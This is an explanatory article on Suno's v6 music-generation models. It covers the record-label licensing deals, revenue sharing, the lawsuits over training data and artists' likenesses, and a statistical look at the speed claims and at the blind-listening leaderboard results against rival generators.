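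BMG, a record company and music publisher, signed with Suno much later, only weeks before the launch. Suno told Music Business Worldwide that it had begun adding BMG's music to the model. Believe announced its deal on 8 September, the day before v6 came out.

Believe distributes music for independent artists and owns TuneCore, which lets musicians put their own songs on streaming platforms. Its agreement covers music from participating artists and labels. In a statement quoted in Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with "music industry partners"* (2026), Believe promised to compensate artists who consent. Under the deal, songs made on Suno can also become eligible for distribution through Believe and TuneCore, although Believe had blocked such songs as recently as April.

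Gizmodo describes v6 as trained on content from all three partners, but at launch the partner content it had been trained on was mainly Warner's. Suno did not announce when it would add the BMG and Believe music, or how much. Adding recordings to a finished model normally requires further training, so v6 could change without getting a new name. A subscriber who notices a change in v6's sound cannot tell whether new training music caused it.

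Universal prefers a "walled garden", where users can't download generated music or distribute it elsewhere, and its licensing deal with Udio, Suno's main rival, is based on one. Suno instead wants to offer reworkings of participating artists' songs alongside its general song generator, and Complete Music Update presumes that this is why Universal is still suing.

### Who gets paid

Suno began sharing revenue with its partners on the day v6 launched. Brody said it is up to the partners to divide their portion among artists and songwriters, and he declined to give Axios the financial terms. Suno reported $300 million in annual recurring revenue in February, so a 10% share, for example, would give the partners $30 million a year to divide, but nobody has published the real percentage.

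Robert Kyncl, Warner's chief executive, told staff that the company's artists and songwriters would share in revenue from Suno's paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*. He called it their first chance to earn from people making music as well as from people listening to it. The Next Web reports that there is still no structure for paying artists for the planned products built around individual performers. Both reports can be right, because Warner can pass on part of the subscription money before those products exist.

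Dividing the money fairly is difficult because a generated song doesn't come with a list of the recordings that influenced it. Warner could pay the same amount for every recording used in training, which would favor an obscure band with ten albums, or pay in proportion to how often people stream each recording, which would favor a famous singer with one album.

In June 2026, the American Federation of Musicians, a trade union, sued Warner and Universal over how they handle money from AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

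Music Business Worldwide quotes a clause in Suno's terms under which "applicable rights holders" may also have the right to revenue from songs that users distribute on other platforms. The quoted clause doesn't identify these rights holders or specify when they would have that right. Brody said that Suno considers anything generated on the service an original creation, though ownership will work differently for the planned artist products.

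### Why Suno withdrew the older models

In its 2024 response to the record companies' lawsuit, Suno said it had trained its model on tens of millions of recordings, presumably including the companies' own. In May 2025, Suno told the companies that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with free tools such as YT-DLP. It formally admitted this in a court filing on 1 September 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*.

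Warner, Universal and Sony sued Suno in June 2024. Warner's settlement committed Suno to launching more advanced, licensed models and retiring the existing ones. The reliable way to remove a recording's influence from a model is to train a new one without it, because training spreads that influence across parameters shared by all the recordings. Deleting the disputed files would therefore not have met Suno's commitment.

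Suno has not conceded that the old training was illegal. It relies on fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and its lawyers call the training "quintessential fair use". Suno decided to retire the models because of a contract with one of the three companies that had sued it; no US court had ordered it to withdraw them.

Suno released version 5.5 in March 2026, four months after the settlement, and it was available for less than six months. Subscribers who tuned Custom Models on it were therefore using a version that Suno had already agreed to replace.

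### Where the lawsuits stand

Retiring the older models doesn't end legal claims over the copying done to train them. The table lists the four cases that matter most for the v6 family, as of early December 2026.

| Case | Position | Does it reach v6? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony, first suit, June 2024 | Covers 560 recordings; fair use still undecided | No, it concerns earlier models |
| Universal and Sony, second suit, September 2026 | Covers 60,202 recordings; Suno has asked for a pause | Yes, through what v6 learned from earlier models |
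| GEMA in Munich | Suno lost on 31 July 2026 | No, the ruling came before v6 |
| Jason Isbell and other artists, September 2026 | Judge refused to dismiss the case | Yes, the complaint now includes v6 demonstrations |

A fair use ruling in the first suit could affect most of the others. In a case about Anthropic's chatbot Claude, a California judge called training on books "spectacularly" transformative, partly because Claude's output didn't resemble the books. Universal and Sony argue that Suno's songs compete with the recordings used to make them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* (2026). Motions that could decide the case are due in April 2027.

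The source of the recordings also matters because, according to Complete Music Update, the judge in the Anthropic case held that fair use fails when a company gets its training material illegally. Universal and Sony therefore amended their first suit in August to accuse Suno of bypassing YouTube's protections against downloading. Suno denies that its downloading was unlawful and argues that the two companies can't sue over protections that belong to YouTube.

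GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, won its case at the Munich Regional Court. The Next Web calls it the first decision of its kind on the continent. The ruling doesn't bind American courts. According to Schwarzkopp, Suno disagreed with it and was considering its options, including an appeal.

The Danish royalty society Koda also sued Suno, in November 2025. The publisher Round Hill Music sued in August 2026 for damages that it says could approach or exceed $1 billion, and Koda's Canadian counterpart, SOCAN, sued on 2 September. Owners of rights to tracks by Elvis Presley and Eminem sued in November 2026, as Chen (2026) reported in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*.

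### Whether the claims reach v6

Universal and Sony filed their second suit on 18 September, nine days after the launch. According to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), the judge had refused in August to let the labels add 61,026 recordings to the first suit and suggested a separate one. In the new complaint, the labels accuse Suno of copying 60,202 recordings to train its models and of bypassing YouTube's protection to get many of them.

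In the complaint, Universal and Sony call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". They argue that the value of their recordings passed into the older models, then into the songs those models generated, and then into v6. They also allege that Suno used distillation, with an older model as the teacher.

Suno's public statements support part of this account. Brody told Axios that the company had incorporated technical and preference learnings from its earlier models. Schwarzkopp reports that Shulman went further on a Billboard podcast, saying that v6 builds on the earlier versions' outputs, experience and user data. 葉 (2026) reports in *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」* that Suno responded to the suit by saying it trained v6 on licensed content, community interactions and the team's accumulated learning, and that the aim wasn't to imitate other people's work. As reported, the response didn't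 address whether the training data included generated songs.

That omission is important because a preference carries far less information than a generated song. A choice between two versions conveys at most one bit, the amount in a yes or no. Suno was making 7 million songs a day in December 2025, or 3.5 million pairs. If users had chosen a version from every pair, a day's choices would have fitted into about 0.44 megabytes, while one three-minute MP3 of ordinary quality takes up nearly 3 megabytes.

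A new model can't learn how a particular singer or drum kit sounds from the choices alone, but it can learn this from generated songs if developers train it to reproduce them. If Suno used older songs only to train a reward model, the link to Universal's and Sony's recordings is weaker but still exists. Suno's training records could show which of these it did.

Even if the records confirmed distillation, Universal and Sony might not win. US law allows a new recording to imitate the sound of an existing one, as long as it doesn't copy the actual audio. A court would have to decide whether training on a generated song counts as copying the recordings that influenced that song.

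At the legal maximum of $150,000 per recording, damages against Suno would come to about $9 billion, more than the $5.4 billion at which investors valued the company in June. Universal and Sony also want a court to order Suno to stop using the protected works immediately. If such an order applied to v6, Suno would have no older model to fall back on.

A ruling may be a long way off. On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until it decides the fair use question in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

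The country singer Jason Isbell and three other artists sued Suno on 1 September, accusing it of exploiting their names and likenesses without consent. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that sixteen more artists, including The Chicks, joined in November, and that the judge refused to dismiss the case. The amended complaint of 24 November adds demonstrations made with v6, as *수노 상대 Jason Isbell 집단소송, 원고 4명서 20명으로…기각 신청도 불발* (송, 2026) reports.

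Licensing the training music wouldn't necessarily defeat this claim, because it concerns a performer's identity rather than a record company's copyright. Suno calls the claims meritless and says it blocks direct requests for a known artist's likeness.

### What users lost and kept

Songs made with the older models are still in users' libraries, and Suno says they remain unchanged. Users can play, share, remaster and cover them, but any new version comes from a v6 model.

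The Dutch music blog Digimuziek reports in *Suno v6* (2026) that the older versions disappeared from the model menu on launch day. Users could see from the November 2025 settlement that the older models would be retired, but those in the middle of a project could no longer finish it with the same model.

No combination of settings is certain to bring an old sound back, because a saved prompt will now run on a different model. If an older model learned a certain style of singing from recordings that Suno left out of the new training data, v6 may have been trained on few similar examples. But v6 may also have learned the style from other recordings, so the only way to find out is to try.

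Digimuziek warns that people who copy their trusted v5 prompts into v6 will be disappointed. For example, it says v6 treats "no male voice" in the style text as a request for a male voice. It also reports that v6 follows directions placed among the lyrics, such as a whispered female voice in the bridge, better than v5 did. Digimuziek published no controlled comparison, and its sources include another site's prompting guide, so these claims still need testing.

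In its v6 FAQ, Suno tells people who preferred an older model that it designed the v6 family to support all the ways they liked to create, and links to a tutorial on how to "achieve the results of your favorite past models". The tutorial starts users on v6-wild but, according to the description Blake Crosley quotes, doesn't aim for an exact match.

v6-wild is a sensible starting point for people who miss the surprises of an earlier version. It's less useful for someone who needs one more song to match an unfinished album. That person could use v6 to make a Cover of a finished track, compare it with the original, and decide whether to remake the older tracks too.

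## Are the new models faster and better?

In the announcement, Shulman calls the v6 models "faster, more expressive and higher quality". He is comparing them with Suno's earlier models, since Suno uses the same words in its FAQ to explain how v6 differs from those. He also claims that v6-mini gives better and faster results than any free model, including competitors' models. Suno doesn't mention competitors in its release notes from the same day, where it says only that v6-mini is faster. Brody made the strongest claim, telling Engadget that tuning had made the v6 family "subjectively the best models on the market".

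| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The family is faster than the older models | Timings of the same prompts on v5.5 and v6, with equally busy servers |
| It is more expressive | Blind ratings of the singing and playing in particular |
| It is of higher quality | Blind comparisons of v5.5 and v6 songs made from the same prompts |
| v6-mini sounds better than any free model | Blind comparisons with every serious free rival |
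| v6-mini is faster than any free model | Timings of the same rivals, adjusted for the length of the music |

Suno published no timings or listening tests with the announcement. It also retired the older models, so nobody outside Suno can time v5.5 any more to compare its speed with v6's. People can still compare quality, because their v5.5 songs remain in their libraries.

### How long a song takes

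As evidence that the models are fast, Brody says users can listen to a track within seconds of writing a prompt. This is the time until a song starts playing, which can be well before the model finishes generating it.

Kim, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Music Arena*, a paper about a public platform for comparing music generators, propose measuring speed by the real-time factor:

real-time factor = seconds of music generated ÷ seconds spent generating it

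A model that makes 30 seconds of music in 3 seconds has a factor of 10. If a model generates a song from beginning to end, as Suno's earlier models did, and its factor is above 1, the listener can start playing the song almost at once without reaching a part that isn't ready. At a factor of 2, a three-minute song takes 90 seconds to finish but can start playing after the first few seconds. At 0.8, it takes 225 seconds, and the listener would have to wait 45 seconds before pressing play to avoid a pause.

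Two models can therefore start equally fast but finish a minute apart. The start time matters most to users who want to hear an idea, while those who want to download the song or edit its ending care about the finish time.

*Suno API*, a page from the unofficial reseller Apiframe, lists roughly 110 seconds as typical for a job that returned two finished songs on the older models, v4 to v5.5. That figure may include time spent waiting in a queue. If each song lasted three minutes and Suno generated both at once, it produced each one at about 1.6 times real-time speed. That is already fast enough for playback to start within seconds, so Brody's remark could be true even if v6 takes as long as v5.5 to finish a song.

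Subscribers can measure the difference in speed between v6 and v6-mini. They could run one prompt ten times in each model, alternating between the two so that busy periods affect both, and time how long each song takes to start playing and to finish generating. The median is a better summary than the average because one stalled request distorts it less. Free users can't make this comparison, and their requests go through the shared queue, so they may wait longer for v6-mini than a subscriber waits for v6, even if v6-mini is faster.

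Comparing v6-mini with free rivals is harder because the rivals don't all make songs of the same length. Google's Lyria 3, which is free in the Gemini app, makes 30-second songs, according to *Gemini's Music Generator*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. If Lyria 3 took 10 seconds to make one and v6-mini took 45 seconds to make a three-minute song, Lyria 3 would finish first, but v6-mini would produce more music per second of waiting, with a real-time factor of 4 against 3. Shulman doesn't say whether "faster" means a shorter wait or a higher real-time factor, and Suno has published neither figure for v6-mini.

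### How blind listening tests work

The evidence on quality is better. Software can score generated music, but Kim and colleagues note that these scores match people's preferences only imperfectly, so the usual test is to ask listeners.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs the most useful test for v6. According to its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, an evaluator hears two songs that different models made from the same prompt and picks the better one. The company hides the models' names until after the vote. It also adjusts every song towards the same loudness, because listeners tend to prefer the louder of two recordings, and converts them to the same file format. The public can vote on the company's website, but only votes from its "validated private evaluators" count towards the scores. Artificial Analysis says it accepts no payment for listing a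 model or for a good result.

The company turns the votes into Elo ratings with the Bradley-Terry method, which finds the set of scores that best explains who beat whom. On the usual Elo scale, the gap between two scores gives the expected share of votes:

share preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

This is the same curve that a reward model uses to predict a user's choice, rescaled so that a 400-point gap corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding 100 points to every model would not change the predictions. The company therefore fixes one model at 1000 and scores the others relative to it.

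The method can also compare models that have few direct votes between them. If v6 usually beats Mureka, a rival song generator, and Mureka usually beats Lyria, the scores predict how v6 would do against Lyria.

### How v6 and v6-mini scored

As of early November 2026, v6 ranked first and v6-mini second among the 13 models on *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for songs with vocals. The table shows the top five models and the best model from each of three other families. The last column applies the formula above, assuming Artificial Analysis uses the standard scale.

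| Model | Elo rating | 95% interval | Votes | Expected to prefer v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v6 | 1144 | 1126–1162 | 3,037 | – |
| Suno v6-mini | 1132 | 1114–1150 | 3,151 | 52% |
| Mureka V9.5 | 1102 | 1084–1120 | 3,107 | 56% |
| Mureka V9 | 1063 | 1045–1081 | 3,097 | 61% |
| Lyria 3.5 | 1051 | 1033–1069 | 3,164 | 63% |
| Eleven Music v2.5 | 1016 | 998–1034 | 3,220 | 68% |
| MiniMax Music 3.0 | 1000 | fixed | 3,299 | 70% |
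| Melodia v3 | 964 | 946–982 | 3,293 | 74% |

v6 has a modest lead over competitors. It would lose 44 in 100 comparisons against Mureka V9.5 and about one in four against the lowest-rated model.

The gap between v6 and v6-mini is too small to show which one listeners prefer. Each score has a margin of error of ±18 points. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is about 25 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 37 points in favour of v6 to 13 in favour of v6-mini. Confirming a 52 to 48 preference would take around 3,200 direct votes between the two models. If Artificial Analysis spread v6's votes evenly over the 12 models it was compared with, only about 250 of those votes were against v6-mini.

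The intervals for v6-mini and Mureka V9.5 also overlap slightly, but the models' scores differ by 30 points, which is more than the margin of error on that difference. Artificial Analysis simulates the whole leaderboard to find each model's possible ranks. It found that either Suno model could be first or second, and that Mureka V9.5 could only be third.

These results support half of Shulman's claim about v6-mini. Listeners preferred Suno's free model to every competitor on the list, free or paid. But the list doesn't cover "any music creation platform". It leaves out Udio, the open model ACE-Step and the basic Lyria 3 in the Gemini app, though it includes two other Lyria models.

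Free users probably gained more from the new models than subscribers did. Free accounts went from v4.5-all to a model that scores about as well as the flagship in this test, while subscribers already had v5.5.

### Whether v6 is better than v5.5

The vocal leaderboard doesn't include v5.5 or v6-wild, so it can't show whether v6 improved on its predecessor. In September 2026, v5.5 had 1171 points on an older test of music without vocals, Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*. The difference between 1171 and 1144 doesn't show that Suno's models got worse, because the older test used votes from the public and fixed a different model, Lyria 2, at 1000.

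Comparing both models with the same competitors doesn't solve the problem either. If the two tests measured the same thing, an improvement from v5.5 to v6 should have increased Suno's lead over each shared competitor by a similar amount.

| Competitor | v5.5's lead, older instrumental test | v6's lead, newer vocal test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mureka V9 | −6 | 81 | +87 |
| Lyria 3.5 | 86 | 93 | +7 |
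| Eleven Music | 169 | 145 | −24 |

The changes are not all in the same direction. Mureka may be better at instrumentals than at singing, which would affect the first row even if Suno's models had not changed.

The older test is still useful for comparing Suno's earlier versions. v5 scored 72 points higher than v4.5, which means about 60% of listeners would prefer v5. v5.5 scored 34 points higher than v5, which means 55% would prefer v5.5. If v6 improved on v5.5 by about as much, most people wouldn't notice the difference by comparing a few songs.

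A subscriber with old songs could test for a large difference between v5.5 and v6. They would take the first version from each of 20 old v5.5 requests, run the same prompts in v6 with Variety at 0, and match the loudness. A friend would then choose between the two songs in each pair without knowing which model made which. Using favourites instead of first versions would compare the best of v5.5 with average songs from v6. Making the new songs would normally use 200 credits.

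If the models were equally good, v6 would win 15 or more of the 20 comparisons only about 2% of the time, so a result like that would be good evidence of an improvement. But if v6 were slightly better and won 55% of comparisons on average, it would still reach 15 wins in only about 6% of such tests. So v6 could be better even if a friend splits the songs evenly.

### What the listening test misses

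Artificial Analysis tests songs of about three minutes, but its evaluators can vote after hearing 10 seconds of each. An evaluator who votes during the first verse won't hear a singer's voice change in the last chorus, the kind of fault that Suno's Max Mode is meant to prevent. Kim and colleagues require only 4 seconds of listening on their platform, but they record which parts each voter played, so researchers can check how much of a song voters heard.

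The test is also a weak measure of how well v6 follows detailed instructions, which are the main reason to use it. Artificial Analysis uses a prepared set of prompts and adds some from users, which must be 25 to 200 characters long, or about 35 words at most. Suno accepts 1,000 characters in the style field and another 5,000 of lyrics, according to Digimuziek. Evaluators also choose the song they prefer, which may not be the one that followed the prompt. A v6 song with the requested banjo could still lose to a prettier song without one.

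Artificial Analysis supplies no lyrics in its test, so each model writes its own. A clumsy line can lose a model votes even when the music is good, so part of the score is irrelevant to someone who brings finished lyrics. The test also doesn't cover editing or prompts that include recordings or pictures.

These omissions may explain why v6-mini scores so close to v6. The smaller model may be nearly as good at everything, or v6 may be better mainly at long songs and complicated requests, which the test hardly includes. Giving both models a list of ten instructions and counting how many each one follows could show which explanation is right.

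Artificial Analysis also doesn't measure variety, because it makes only one song per prompt with each model. This would put v6-wild at a disadvantage. If half of its songs were better than anything a steadier competitor makes and the other half were worse, v6-wild would win half the time in a test with one song each, and the two models would have equal scores. But a Suno user gets two versions and can discard the worse one. The better of two would win 75% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 191 points, and the best of four would win 94% of the time, a lead of about 470.

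Suno's preference data and Artificial Analysis' votes both record which of two songs people liked better, so preference tuning should help a model do well in the test. The score is still a fair measure of what listeners choose, but v6 would probably score higher than a model that Suno had deliberately tuned less towards average taste.

The answer also depends on who listens. Kim and colleagues expect the voters on their platform to be disproportionately American and enthusiastic about AI. Artificial Analysis's methodology doesn't describe its private evaluators, so it's unclear how many know much about, say, Brazilian samba or German folk songs. In slides for a conference talk, also titled *Music Arena* (2025), the platform's developers add that a controlled listening test isn't the same as enjoying music in everyday life. People may prefer a striking song at first but tire of it after hearing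 it several times.

A preference also doesn't show that either song is good. An Elo rating built only from choices between two songs would be the same whether evaluators loved both or disliked both, though voters on Kim and colleagues' platform can choose "both are bad".

### What reviewers and musicians heard

The most sceptical account of v6 comes from the Japanese reviewer whose launch-day notes Roo Knows summarises. The reviewer couldn't clearly distinguish v6 from v5.5 but found v6-mini surprisingly strong for a free model. These are one person's impressions, reported second-hand, but they fit the listening tests quite well. The tests suggest that v6 is a small step up for subscribers and differs little from v6-mini.

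Digimuziek is more positive about control than about sound. It reports that v6 can interpret more musical language and that users can prompt it much as they would ChatGPT, including in Dutch. It also warns, again without a controlled comparison, that vague prompts give worse results than before because they leave the model more room for interpretation.

Digimuziek also notes that the two versions from a single request can differ from each other more than two songs from deliberately different prompts do. This is a good reason to distrust online demonstrations that compare one v5.5 song with one v6 song, since the difference may be no larger than that between two v6 songs.

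Marcus Schmahl of the music technology site Gearnews concludes that v6 gives producers much more creative control, and he singles out the new sampling and editing features. His article is a launch report, so it's better evidence of what the features offer than of how well they work.

Ali Gatie, the singer-songwriter who makes demos with Suno, told Axios that he wasn't impressed when he first tried it several years ago, but came back as the technology improved. His experience suggests that Suno has got better, but he doesn't credit v6 in particular. He also isn't a disinterested judge, because he is trying out a way for fans to remix his songs on Suno, which he hopes will earn artists money.

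None of them tests the claim that v6 is "more expressive". The overall preference votes don't separate expression from the melody, the mix or the lyrics. According to Creator Handbook's *Suno's new AI music tool v5 improves sound quality*, critics found v5's vocals "polished yet impersonal", even though the mixes were cleaner and the instruments easier to tell apart. So expression and sound quality can improve separately. To test expression, listeners could hear v5 and v6 sing the same sad lyrics and judge only whether the singer sounds as if the words matter.

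### Whether tuning matters more than the training music

Music Business Worldwide asked Brody how v6 could be better than its predecessors without recordings from Universal and Sony. He credited research and tuning more than the training data.

Developers usually test such a claim with an ablation, changing one ingredient at a time and comparing the results, but Suno changed both ingredients between v5.5 and v6.

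| | Old training music | New training music |
|---|---|---|
| Old methods | v5.5 | Not released |
| New methods | Not released | v6 |

Nobody has published a test that includes both v5.5 and v6. Even if one put v6 40 points ahead, outsiders would need at least one of the two missing models to tell how much of the difference came from the new methods and how much from the change of music. The new methods might have added 100 points while the change of music took away 60, which would prove Brody right. But the methods might also have added 10 points and the music 30.

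If Suno's account of the training data is accurate, a model can come first on the vocal leaderboard without being trained directly on Universal's or Sony's recordings. This doesn't show that training music is unimportant, since v6 might have done much worse without Warner's recordings.

Brody's distinction is also less clear than it sounds, because preference tuning needs data too. If that data came from choices between songs made by the older models, v6 may have benefited from the disputed recordings through what he counts as tuning.

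In the interview with Sequoia Capital before v6, Shulman similarly argued that music isn't a problem of scale in the way that language models are. This fits Brody's view that more recordings alone wouldn't produce a better model. But both men run Suno, which pays for some recordings, is in court over others, and benefits if people believe that no particular catalogue is essential.

Scores for separate genres would be a better test than the overall ranking. Artificial Analysis calculates them once a genre has enough votes. If the new training music is weaker in jazz, for example, v6 could score lower than v5.5 in jazz and higher in pop, leaving the overall score unchanged. Adding v5.5 to the test could reveal such losses, and Artificial Analysis could still add it if it has kept v5.5 songs made from the same prompts.
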